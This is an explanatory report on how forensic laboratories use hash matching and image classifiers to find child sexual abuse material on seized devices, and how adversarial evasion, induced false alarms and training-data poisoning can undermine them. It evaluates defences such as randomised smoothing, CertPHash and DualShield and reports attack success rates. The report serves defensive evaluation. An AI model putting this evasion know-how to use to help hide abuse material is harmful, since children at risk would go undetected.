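# Adversarial Manipulation of Image Classifiers in Forensic Examinations for Child Sexual Abuse Material

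## How image classifiers are used when seized devices are examined

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images or videos that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Police who suspect someone of holding it seize that person's phones, computers and storage drives, and a digital forensic laboratory searches them. One device can hold hundreds of thousands of files, so laboratories rely on software to narrow the search. Hash matching compares each file with a database of material that police have already identified. An image classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a file is to belong to a category, so it can also pick out material that police have not identified before.

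These tools make mistakes on ordinary files, and they are also run on files that belonged to people with a strong motive to make them fail. Offenders use online forums to share advice on avoiding detection, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to a file, or to a model's training data, meant to make a detector err. How much it matters in a given case depends on where in the examination the tool is used and on what happens to the files it misses.

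*Evincing Offence* (Rappert, Wilson-Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of how police examine seized devices, based on more than 170 hours of observation and 67 interviews across four English forces between 2018 and 2020. More than 80% of the cases that needed digital examination in those forces concerned "indecent images of children", the term English law uses for child sexual abuse material.

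### From seizure to a working copy

Many investigations start with a report from an online platform. American companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes British cases to the National Crime Agency, and the agency sends them to local forces. Officers then search the suspect's home and choose which devices to take. Triage happens at this point or soon after. It is a first pass over the data to decide what examiners look at first or most closely. In Forensic Focus' *Devon & Cornwall Police's Steve Slater on Implementing RASSO Changes*, Slater describes the "search pack" that frontline officers run on suspects' devices in child abuse cases. It contains the hash values of known images, known keywords and known file locations.

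Devices that go on to the laboratory join a queue ordered by risk score. An examiner makes a forensic image of each device and works on that to keep the original unaltered. The image is a complete copy of the device's storage and can include the remains of deleted files. Later steps can find only material that is in the copy.

### Matching files against known material

The examiner's software next computes a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short string calculated from the file's exact contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and for practical purposes different files never do. Laboratories compare the hashes with lists of harmless files, such as operating system components, which the examiner can set aside, and with lists of known CSAM, to identify files that need the examiner's attention.

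Exact matching fails when a copy differs at all from the original, even if the two look the same to a person. A perceptual hash fingerprints the picture's appearance, so the fingerprint stays similar when someone alters the image slightly. The best-known version is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which the company gave to law enforcement in 2012. A Microsoft director told the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), a British public inquiry, that the software turns an image into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings of known images (IICSA, *Detection of images*). Close similarity suggests they show the same picture. Someone has to choose how similar the strings must be to count as a match. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also produces more chance matches between unrelated pictures. For video, the software breaks the footage into key frames and fingerprints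 each one.

In Britain the reference collection is the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which every UK police force can use. It held over 13 million images by January 2019. The images are graded by people. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet, eleven graders and five quality assurance staff had assessed 2,883,015 hashes for the database by the end of 2024. An image gains "trusted" status once three police forces have independently given it the same severity grade, and officers who find it on another device do not need to view it again. One force, quoted in the Home Office's guidance *Child abuse image database (CAID)*, said this cut the work on a case of 10,000 images from up to three days to an hour.

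A hash match applies an earlier human judgement to a file on a new device. This is safe for an exact match, because the file is the same one the graders saw. A perceptual match also assumes that the two pictures are versions of the same image, and there is good reason for someone to check that.

A database contains only images that someone has already found. Border officers in the UK can now scan a phone for CAID material in about 15 seconds, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that the scan will not detect "first-generation" material, meaning newly made images that are not yet in the database. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* similarly warns prosecutors in England and Wales that triage may miss a device that contains only first-generation images of contact abuse. This gap matters because a suspect who makes such images has direct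 access to a child, who may still be in danger.

### Scoring files that no database holds

Hash matching can only identify a picture if some version of it is already in the database, but a classifier can also help with new pictures. Its developers show a model many labelled examples, some of CSAM and some of other images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. The trained model can then score a new picture based on visual patterns that the picture shares with the training examples.

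Thorn's *Accelerating child victim identification* (2025) reports that the classifier finds suspected new material that hashing alone would miss, and that such material often shows children in active abuse. Thorn is a nonprofit that makes the tool, so its claims about the tool's performance deserve some caution, but the reasoning behind the comparison with hashing applies to any classifier. Image generators have added to the material that hashing misses, since a new synthetic image is not yet in any database. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025.

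Classifiers differ in which parts of an image they analyse. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) compares three designs. The first is an end-to-end model that classifies the whole image, the second detects the people in the image before classifying it, and the third detects private body parts. The end-to-end model did best, with an accuracy of 90.17% after the researchers added neutral images and adult pornography to its training set. They concluded that the detection-based designs could not serve as a final classifier on their own but were still worth including in a larger system.

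Some classifiers analyse file names and folder paths instead of the images themselves, which takes far less computing. *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) reports an average recall of 0.98 across classes for a model trained this way. The paper treats the deliberate distortion of words in file names by the files' owners as the main difficulty of the task.

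A classifier's score is a reason to look at a file but does not establish what the file shows. In the English forces, officers view the extracted images and place each one in one of three severity categories, of which A is the most serious. Forensic examiners then check the officers' work. The Home Office describes CAID's own classifier as an aid to grading by trained officers. The examiners whom Rappert and colleagues interviewed said repeatedly that automated results needed human verification, although people also disagree about some images, especially about the age of older children. Newly graded images then enter CAID with their hashes, so hash matching can find the same picture on later devices, whether a classifier or an officer found it first.

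### Recall, precision and the rarity of relevant files

To turn scores into a list for review, the laboratory chooses a threshold, the score above which the software flags a file. Recall is the share of relevant files that the software flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that are relevant. People easily confuse the two measures, which can differ greatly on a typical device.

Suppose a device holds 200,000 images, of which 200 are relevant. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless images.

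| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant images | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless images | 3,996 | 195,804 | 199,800 |
| All images | 4,186 | 195,814 | 200,000 |

The tool finds 190 of the 200 relevant images and misses 10. It also flags 3,996 harmless ones, so its precision is 190 divided by 4,186, or about 4.5%. More than 95 of every 100 flagged images are false alarms, even though the tool wrongly flags only one harmless image in fifty, because there are 999 harmless images for every relevant one.

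Precision therefore depends on both the tool and the device. If 20,000 of the 200,000 images were relevant, the same classifier at the same threshold would flag 19,000 of them along with 3,600 harmless ones, and precision would rise to about 84%. A precision figure from a test collection rich in CSAM is a poor guide to the tool's precision on a family computer with a handful of relevant files.

Accuracy, the share of all files that a tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The classifier in the example is right about 98% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time while missing every abuse image. For the same reason, a single figure like the 90.17% above is of little use to an examiner without the recall, the false-alarm rate and the make-up of the test set.

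Even at 4.5% precision, the tool can be well worth using. An officer might take two days to view 50,000 images, according to an estimate in Rappert and colleagues' study, so viewing all 200,000 would take eight days, while viewing the 4,186 flagged images would take less than a fifth of a day. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but miss more files, and lowering it would recover some of the ten missed files but add hundreds or thousands of harmless images. The right setting depends on how much a missed image matters compared with an hour of someone's time. The laboratory and the investigators should make that decision themselves rather than simply accept a vendor's default.

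### Ordinary error and deliberate manipulation

The ten missed images and the 3,996 false alarms in the example are ordinary errors that nobody caused on purpose. They arise because the training examples were incomplete, a picture is dark, or a harmless beach photograph resembles abuse material. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in its official terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which uses "adversarial" only for attacks and not for failures such as plain inaccuracy.

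A laboratory can estimate a classifier's ordinary error in advance, during validation, which the UK guidance *Method validation in digital forensics* describes as showing that a method is fit for its specific purpose and that people understand its limits. The estimate applies to a new device only if the device's files resemble the test files. Someone who alters files to mislead a detector is trying to make them differ from the test files, so a recall of 95% on unaltered images is no evidence of 95% recall on altered ones.

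Manipulation can take place when the tool examines a file or much earlier, when its developers train it. Evasion means altering a file so that the tool misses relevant material. In the example, it moves images from the 190 the tool finds to the 10 it misses. The child in the picture is most at risk. If the image is already in circulation, another police force may have it, and the child may already be safe. But if it is new, this device may be the only place where police could have found it, and the abuse may continue.

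An attacker can also induce a false alarm, making the tool flag a harmless file. An examiner who opens the file can usually dismiss it within seconds, but the danger to a wrongly suspected person grows when someone acts on the flag alone. At the border, for instance, the officer who runs the CAID scan receives an alert without seeing the image, so a false match could put a traveller under serious suspicion before anyone has looked at it.

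False alarms, whether ordinary or induced, also burden the examiner. Someone must open each file expecting that it may show a child's abuse, which delays review of the files that do. Thorn presents its classifier partly as protection for staff. It describes the vicarious trauma that repeated exposure causes and argues that sorting files by likelihood lets investigators choose when to view the worst of them. Frequent false alarms remove some of that benefit.

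Training data is poisoned when someone manipulates the examples from which a model learns. This can make the model worse overall or wrong only about certain inputs, so examiners may miss children or suspect people falsely. A poisoned model brings the same fault to every device a laboratory examines until someone notices and retrains it, whereas an altered file affects the examination of the devices that hold it. The provenance of training data matters for police tools because the data comes partly from suspects. According to the *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) Innovation Lab privacy notice*, the UK government's development unit creates and evaluates new tools with images from CAID, some of which come from seized devices, and with "distraction data" from third parties. People grade suspects' files before they enter the training set, which helps protect against wrong labels,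 but graders judge what a picture shows and do not look for changes meant to manipulate a model.

### Ordering the queue or cutting it

The harm from a missed file depends heavily on how the laboratory handles files with low scores. It can sort all the files by score, so that reviewers start with the most likely and work down, or it can treat the threshold as a cut-off and leave everything below it unreviewed.

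With a cut-off, nobody reviews the ten missed images in the example or the other 195,804 unflagged files, so the ten images drop out of the case and nobody learns that they existed. With a sorted queue, a reviewer may still reach them later, or may find them sooner by another route, for instance because a file in the same folder scored highly. An evasion attempt that would have hidden an image altogether then only delays its discovery. Delay does harm when police can hold a suspect for only a limited time or a child is at risk, but people can recover from it.

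The sources mostly describe classifiers as a way to prioritise images for review. IICSA recorded that Google's classifier does this, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for software developers explains that a higher review priority from Google means a greater likelihood of CSAM. However, all four police forces that Rappert and colleagues studied used triage to eliminate devices from an investigation, not to rank them. They had reason to, since one force had found before introducing triage that about 70% of seized exhibits held nothing of value, but the researchers judged that elimination risked missing crucial evidence. Elimination also weakens the case for having a classifier, because if officers triage with known hashes and keywords, a device holding only new material can leave the investigation before any classifier has run on it.

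Officers told the researchers about a case that shows the risk of leaving devices unexamined, although police, not a classifier, made that choice. A suspect pointed police to the device that held his images, they seized only that device, and he received a minor custodial sentence. Four years later, police arrested him again and seized all his devices. On one of the computers, examiners found pictures of him abusing his daughter, taken three years before the first arrest.

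Sorting keeps its advantage over discarding files only if someone keeps working down the list. Under the CPS's streamlined approach for suspects whom police assess as low-risk, prosecutors need not ask for more images before a charging decision once investigators have graded 250 in Category A or, if there are none in that category, 1,000 in total. An image that evasion has pushed below the point where the reviewer stops is missed, just as if the software had discarded it. Officers and examiners told Rappert and colleagues they worried that such strategies could miss graver crimes, including ongoing abuse. Under the CPS guidance, which partly addresses this concern, investigators should keep viewing images to identify victims after they have enough for a charge, and the court should be told what they did not examine, how they selected files and what spot checks they made.

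Examiners are under considerable pressure to stop examinations early. Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Why the Digital Evidence Backlog Is Becoming a Crisis for Policing*, a profile of a company that sells triage software, cites House of Lords research from February 2026 that put the backlog in England and Wales at more than 20,000 devices. *Met to use AI for faster identification of child sexual abuse victims* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Metropolitan Police was examining whether AI could speed up the grading and prioritising of abuse imagery, to spare officers from reviewing it manually. If the software only sets priorities, an officer can still catch an image that it scored too low, but if it grades images and no officer looks at them afterwards, wrong grades go uncorrected.

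## What theory says about small changes and classifier decisions

A classifier can find 95% of the relevant images in a validation test and still change its decision about one of them after an alteration too small for a person to see. To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. Each number ranges from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. Mathematicians treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so a slight alteration moves the picture to a nearby point.

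### Decision boundaries

The classifier gives every point in this space a score, and the threshold separates the points the software flags from the rest. The decision boundary is the surface where the two regions meet. A small alteration to a picture can change the decision if, and only if, the picture lies close to this boundary.

Accuracy and recall depend only on which side of the decision boundary each test picture falls, not on its distance from the boundary. A model can therefore classify nearly every test picture correctly even if most of them lie very close to the boundary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% under small adversarial changes to each image.

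A classifier can score one category far above the others even when a small change to the image would alter its decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, mapped the scores around one small photograph. An ordinary network scored the top category 10.2 points above the next, but that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, equivalent in a picture of that size to changing each pixel value by a third of one level. An examiner therefore cannot assume that an unflagged file with a very low score is safe from manipulation.

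Researchers still disagree about why training leaves the boundary so close. NIST mentions that models may rely on visual patterns that help predict the category but do not match human perception. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the closeness to the size of the region a network assigns to each category. They estimate that natural photographs of one category vary in only 10 to 20 independent ways, while the images a network confidently places in that category vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways. A region that large passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of other things. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were also more robust, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

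*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial visual task where the true boundary between categories was known. Ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, often on pictures that people find obvious. If abuse-material classifiers behave the same way, their ordinary errors will often involve hard cases, such as an older teenager of uncertain age, but a manipulated file they miss could show abuse that any examiner would recognise at once.

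### Testing and proof

Average accuracy measures how well a model performs on unaltered images. Empirical robustness is the share of decisions that stay correct when testers apply a chosen set of alterations. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee, calculated separately for each image, that no change below a stated size alters the decision.

Passing a set of tests is not a guarantee, because the tests cover a tiny part of what an adversary could do. If each of the 150,528 numbers may go up by one level, go down by one or stay the same, the count of possible altered pictures has more than 71,000 digits. A tester who tries a million of them at random without changing the decision has good evidence that failures are rare among random changes, but an adversary does not choose at random and needs only one failure. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial changes rarely occur by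 chance unless they are large, even in models that are vulnerable to many such changes.

Testers can instead run the strongest attacks they know, but passing shows only that the model withstood those attacks. NIST describes many defences that passed weak tests and later failed stronger ones, including 13 defeated by one research group. Accuracy under known attacks is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may fool it on more images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to the chosen size would alter the decision. It is a lower limit, because a decision can be stable even if no one can prove it.

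A model's accuracy in attack tests can be far higher than its certified accuracy, which is backed by proof. Adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data, can make a model hard to mislead without proving that it will resist attack. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained model keeps 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, but none of that 74% is certified. When a vendor quotes a robustness figure, the laboratory should ask whether it is certified or comes from tests and, if it comes from tests, which alterations the testers tried.

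### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for any classifier, including very large ones. The software adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its standard deviation, σ, sets its strength. Researchers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 means typical changes of about 64 levels out of 255, visible as heavy grain.

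The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. A small alteration shifts the whole cloud slightly, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies that gets each answer can change only gradually. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how gradually. When there are two possible answers, such as "flag" and "do not flag", no alteration shorter than R can change the majority answer, where

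R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the winning answer's share of the copies, and it must exceed one half. A proportion p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Suppose at least 90% of the copies of an image are classified as "do not flag". The classifier most vulnerable to a given alteration would have a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration, 0.32 from the image, with the other 10% of the copies beyond it. Moving the image 0.1 towards that boundary cuts the "do not flag" share from 90% to 81%, and moving it 0.2 cuts the share to 68%. The share reaches 50%, where the majority can change, only at 0.32. Any other classifier with the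 same vote would keep at least as large a share, so the proof holds regardless of how the real classifier works.

The software can run only a limited number of copies, so p is a cautious estimate of the winning share. Even if 100 out of 100 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.93, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to about 0.95. A 0.1% chance of overstating the radius for each image allows up to 200 faulty certificates, on average, among 200,000 images, so a laboratory that certifies whole devices should set a stricter confidence level.

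An examiner has only the file from the device, which someone may already have altered. The guarantee still helps, because distance is the same in both directions. If the software certifies its decision on the received file at 0.32, then any original less than 0.32 away would have received the same decision. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, stress that a missing certificate does not show that an image is vulnerable, let alone that anyone has altered it.

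A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, smoothing certified decisions for about 70% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but those decisions were correct for only 56% of all images and wrong for the other 14%. Similarly, when a classifier misses a relevant image through ordinary error, its "do not flag" decision can still have a valid certificate.

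### How small the guaranteed distance is

The radius is a distance across the whole image, called the ℓ2 distance. It is calculated by squaring the change in each of the 150,528 numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. An adversary can reach the same distance with a large change to a few numbers or a tiny change to many. The table converts two radii back to the 0–255 scale, assuming that every altered number changes by the same amount.

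| Numbers altered | Change to each at radius 1.0 | Change to each at radius 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 levels | 82 levels |
| 100 | 25 levels | 8 levels |
| 1,000 | 8 levels | 2.6 levels |
| All 150,528 | 0.66 of a level | 0.21 of a level |

A radius of 0.32 allows each number to change by about a fifth of one level if the change is spread evenly over the whole picture, which is less than the smallest step on the scale. Brightening every number by one level, which nobody would notice, moves the picture a distance of about 1.5, nearly five times the guaranteed radius. Such a change will seldom alter a decision, but the certificate does not rule it out. A certificate of this size therefore covers only some of the changes that a person would not notice.

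### What certification costs

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of ordinary images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certificate at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, ordinary accuracy was 57%, and 37% of images were correct with a certificate at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were correct with a certificate at radius 3.0. These percentages do not carry over to a tool that makes a two-way decision, because ImageNet models choose among 1,000 categories, but the same trade-off applies.

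For a police laboratory, the accuracy lost to smoothing may do more harm than the manipulation that smoothing guards against. If smoothing lowered recall from 95% to 90% on the device with 200 relevant images, the tool would miss ten more of them, whether or not the owner had altered anything. Developers can limit the loss by training the model on noisy images, but they need access to the training process. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, found that certified accuracy dropped sharply without such training, so a laboratory cannot expect useful certificates from just adding smoothing to a finished product.

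The other main drawback is computing time. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, 200,000 images would take about 255 days. With the 2,000 copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues used, the job would take about five days on the same card, and newer hardware is faster. The laboratory cannot save time by certifying only the flagged files, because images that evade the classifier are among the unflagged files, which make up nearly everything on the device.

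A smoothed decision without a certificate takes much less time. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, and at that rate the whole device would take a little over eight hours. Their software returned no decision for 12% of images because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An adversary might aim for this outcome, so a laboratory should send such images to a reviewer and not count them as unflagged.

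Researchers are also trying to reduce the computation that certificates require. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation and report a nearly tenfold reduction. The calculation approximates how the network behaves near the image, so a laboratory would have to check that the approximation suits its model. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run by accepting a weaker guarantee. In their main experiment, the guarantee allows at most 5% of images, on average, to be approved even though an alteration has flipped the decision.

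That average is poorly suited to seized devices because it covers all images together rather than any particular category. Only one image in a thousand on the example device is relevant, so the software could wrongly approve all 200 of them and still stay far below 5% overall. The guarantee also assumes that the device's original images resemble those used to calibrate the method, which a laboratory often cannot confirm.

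Another approach builds the limit into the model, so that its score can change by at most K for each unit of distance. An image whose score is s away from the threshold then has a guaranteed radius of s divided by K, which can be computed in one run without sampling. Such networks have long been less accurate on large image collections, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to between one and two billion parameters with better results. Developers must build the limit in from the start, whereas smoothing can be applied to an existing model.

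### Changes that a certificate does not cover

Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the vote is the only thing known about a classifier, their guarantee cannot extend beyond changes within the ℓ2 radius. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had to derive a separate certificate for an adversary who may alter only a limited number of values, but each by any amount. A laboratory cannot use the radius from one kind of certificate as the radius for the other.

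Many everyday edits fall outside these guarantees because they change almost every pixel. Rotating a picture slightly, for example, leaves its content intact but can move it far from the original in ℓ2 distance. The same limit applies to perceptual hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which certifies hash matches to a radius of about 0.3 but excludes changes of colour and geometry from the guarantee.

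Certificates for altered files don't protect against poisoned training data either. They show that small changes to a file won't change a given model's decision, but a poisoned model's decision can be wrong and still pass that test. NIST lists separate certified defences against poisoning. Some split the training data into parts, train a model on each and have the models vote, so that a few bad examples can affect only a few votes.

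Finally, a guarantee depends on the software that calculates it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a given radius, but the auditors could still change the model's decisions within that radius. The theorem was sound, but the program did not implement it correctly. A laboratory that relies on certificates therefore has to validate the certifying software as well as the classifier.

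## Controlled experiments on making detection harder to defeat

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested defences for perceptual hashes and image classifiers. They all used everyday photographs, AI-generated pictures or explicit images from public collections instead of CSAM, so their figures are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how well a tool will work in a police laboratory.

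### How fragile deployed hashes are

Researchers disagree about how easily someone can defeat the perceptual hashes already in use. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested three widely used hashes on 100 photographs and concluded that the hashes were notably robust. They argued that earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion because those studies set no realistic limits on how far an attacker could distort the picture or how many attempts the attacker could make. However, their results varied widely among the three hashes, so their general conclusion is a poor reason to trust any particular hash.

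An attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Madden and colleagues assumed an outsider who could see only the hash the software returned for each picture. Sun and colleagues tested eight neural-network hashes against both outsiders and attackers who knew the whole system. An attack succeeded if the altered copy of a known image no longer matched the original. Without added defences, informed attackers succeeded 98.6% of the time and outsiders 20.6%. A suspect is unlikely to know exactly how a laboratory has set up its software, but some hashing programs are public, so the laboratory should not rely on secrecy.

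Madden and colleagues propose a defence against outside attackers, who can submit many versions of a picture and learn from how the hash changes each time. To make this feedback unreliable, the software randomly flips some of the hash's bits (its ones and zeros). When a tenth of the bits were flipped, the best attack on the most affected hash succeeded about 70% less often.

Randomly reversing some of a hash's bits suits an online service that answers queries from the public, but a police laboratory does not send hashes back to suspects, so it gives them little feedback to exploit. Reversing bits also makes genuine copies harder to match. If an ordinary edit has changed 10% of a hash's bits, reversing a random 10% raises the difference from the original to about 18%. Two runs on the same file could also give different answers, which an examiner might have to explain in court.

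### Training a hash with guarantees

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first perceptual hash with provable guarantees against both evasion and induced false alarms. It is a neural network that learns to imitate the hashes of an existing system. The training software gives each pixel a range of values, such as everything within 8 levels of the original, and calculates the range of hashes that could result, rather than testing alterations one at a time.

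Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network whose input lies between −1 and 2. The first layer doubles the input, giving a range of −2 to 4, and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, narrowing the range to 0 to 4. Two more layers multiply by 3 and then by 4, giving a final range of 0 to 48. In the real system, if every hash in the final range is close enough to the original to count as a match, no alteration within the limit can evade detection.

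A hash that barely changes when someone alters a picture is hard to evade, but it may also barely differ between different pictures. CertPHash's training therefore penalises the network both when altering a picture could change its hash too much and when the hashes of different pictures could be too similar.

Yang and colleagues tested protection against evasion on 10,000 everyday photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels, a far wider limit than that of a typical smoothing certificate. All 10,000 photographs had a guarantee against evasion within this limit. When the researchers used adversarial training instead, only one photograph (0.01%) did.

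The researchers also attacked the hashes with changes that could exceed the guaranteed limit. Evasion succeeded 89% of the time against an ordinarily trained network, 69% against the adversarially trained one and 1% against CertPHash. Sun and colleagues defeated two versions of CertPHash about 94% of the time with informed attacks that went far beyond the guaranteed limit, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how CertPHash performs against stronger attacks.

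Protection against false matches is less certain. The proof needs so much computation that Yang and colleagues could run it only on handwritten digits, with a small four-layer network. They ruled out false matches with the rest of the test set for about 95% of those images. For photographs they had to rely on attack tests, in which attempts to force a false match succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 22% for the adversarially trained network.

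Yang and colleagues also trained CertPHash on 50,000 explicit images and 50,000 portraits of celebrities, then tested it on 6,000 of each. All 6,000 explicit test images had the guarantee against evasion. They separately measured how well the hash recognised copies after ordinary edits, some extreme, that the guarantee does not cover. On average, edited copies were closer to their originals than unrelated pictures were in about 91% of cases, compared with 80% for an existing hash.

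To adopt CertPHash, police would have to compute new hashes from the reference images, because the network imitates existing hashes only approximately. The operators of CAID hold the images and could do this, but a laboratory that holds only hash lists could not. The operators could also check the guarantee once for each reference image, and examiners would still compute one hash per file. Training on the everyday photographs took about six hours on one graphics card, compared with just over one hour for an ordinary network.

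The guarantee's limit is measured from the exact version of the picture in the database. A copy that websites have resized and recompressed may already be outside that limit before anyone tries to hide it.

### Protecting existing hashes

Sun and colleagues designed DualShield to protect a hash without retraining it. Before an owner publishes an image, the software alters it slightly so that later copies will be harder to push out of matching range. When someone submits a file for comparison, the software applies randomised smoothing to the match decision, adding noise to both the file and the reference image.

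The researchers tested the eight hashes on two collections of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. The table gives the averages across all eight.

| Defence | Successful attacks, attacker knows the system | Successful attacks, attacker does not | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | Not comparable |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and altered reference images | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

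Police could use only the smoothing, because offenders already circulate the images that police are looking for and nobody can alter them before publication. Smoothing alone more than halved the success rate of informed attackers, but it reduced that of outsiders only from 20.6% to 18.0%. The large improvement against outsiders came from altering images before publication.

Even the full defence worked much better for some hashes than for others. Informed attackers never defeated two of the eight, but they succeeded 43.7% of the time against the weakest. Averaged across the hashes, their success rate rose from about 0.1% with the smallest changes to 30.8% with the largest. The largest changes noticeably degraded the picture, which may discourage someone who wants to share a good copy but is a weak safeguard if the owner will accept a poorer one.

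DualShield can also make a hash worse at recognising ordinary copies. With the full defence, one hash missed 23.6% of copies with common edits, up from 0.5%, while the other seven hashes each missed less than 10%. Ordinary edits are probably much more common on seized devices than deliberate manipulation, so a hash with the larger loss could lose more matches than the defence saves. Sun and colleagues link the larger losses to stronger alteration of the reference images. A laboratory that used smoothing alone would need to measure its effect on ordinary copies separately.

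Smoothing also requires the reference images themselves, because the software adds noise to them before hashing, and many laboratories hold only hash lists. A central database could send out hashes of several noisy copies of each image, but this would need testing first because Sun and colleagues' results are for fresh noise in every comparison. Computing time is another obstacle, since comparing 200,000 files with 13 million references involves 2.6 trillion pairs, before any repetition. The laboratory could smooth only the pairs that narrowly fail to match, but it would then miss any file that manipulation had pushed further from a match.

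### Chance matches in a large database

A hash can appear robust because it matches too much. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one version of CertPHash matched every pair of unrelated images, with or without DualShield. Its perfect resistance to evasion under DualShield is therefore meaningless, since it matches images whether or not they are related. Excluding this hash raises the average success of informed attackers against the full defence from 11.8% to 13.5%.

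Even much lower rates of chance matching are a problem when police compare each file with millions of references. The other version of CertPHash matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a harmless file would match about 770,000 of the 13 million images in CAID. Four of the eight hashes had a reported rate of 0.0% before the researchers added a defence, but a rate just under 0.05% also rounds to 0.0% and would produce nearly 6,500 chance matches per file.

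Before adopting a new hash, a laboratory needs a false-match rate from a test against a database of realistic size, because a test on pairs of pictures cannot show that the hash is precise enough for casework. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends manual review of possible matches because of chance collisions and attacks.

### Adversarial training for classifiers

The experiment closest to police use of a classifier is in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with CLIP, a general-purpose model that converts a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. During adversarial training, the software repeatedly searched for the small alteration to a picture that changed these numbers most, then adjusted the model to keep them close to those of the original picture.

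To detect explicit images, the researchers compared each picture's description with those of a small pool of labelled pictures and gave it the label of the closest one. They also tested an existing detector, trained on 240,000 images, and a combination that flagged a picture if either that detector or the adversarially trained one did. In the attacks, they altered explicit images to look harmless to the detector and harmless images to look explicit.

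| Detector | Explicit images flagged, unaltered | Explicit images flagged, under attack | Harmless images flagged, unaltered | Harmless images flagged, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% | 43.6% |
| Existing detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% | 86.9% |
| Existing detector and adversarially trained CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |

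Adversarial training lowered CLIP's recall by one percentage point on unaltered images and raised it by nearly 79 points on manipulated ones. At those rates, the adversarially trained model finds more relevant images overall than ordinary CLIP if someone has manipulated more than about 1.3% of them. It would also wrongly flag about 6,400 more of the 199,800 harmless images on the earlier example device. An officer who views 25,000 images a day would need about a quarter of a day to check the extra flagged images.

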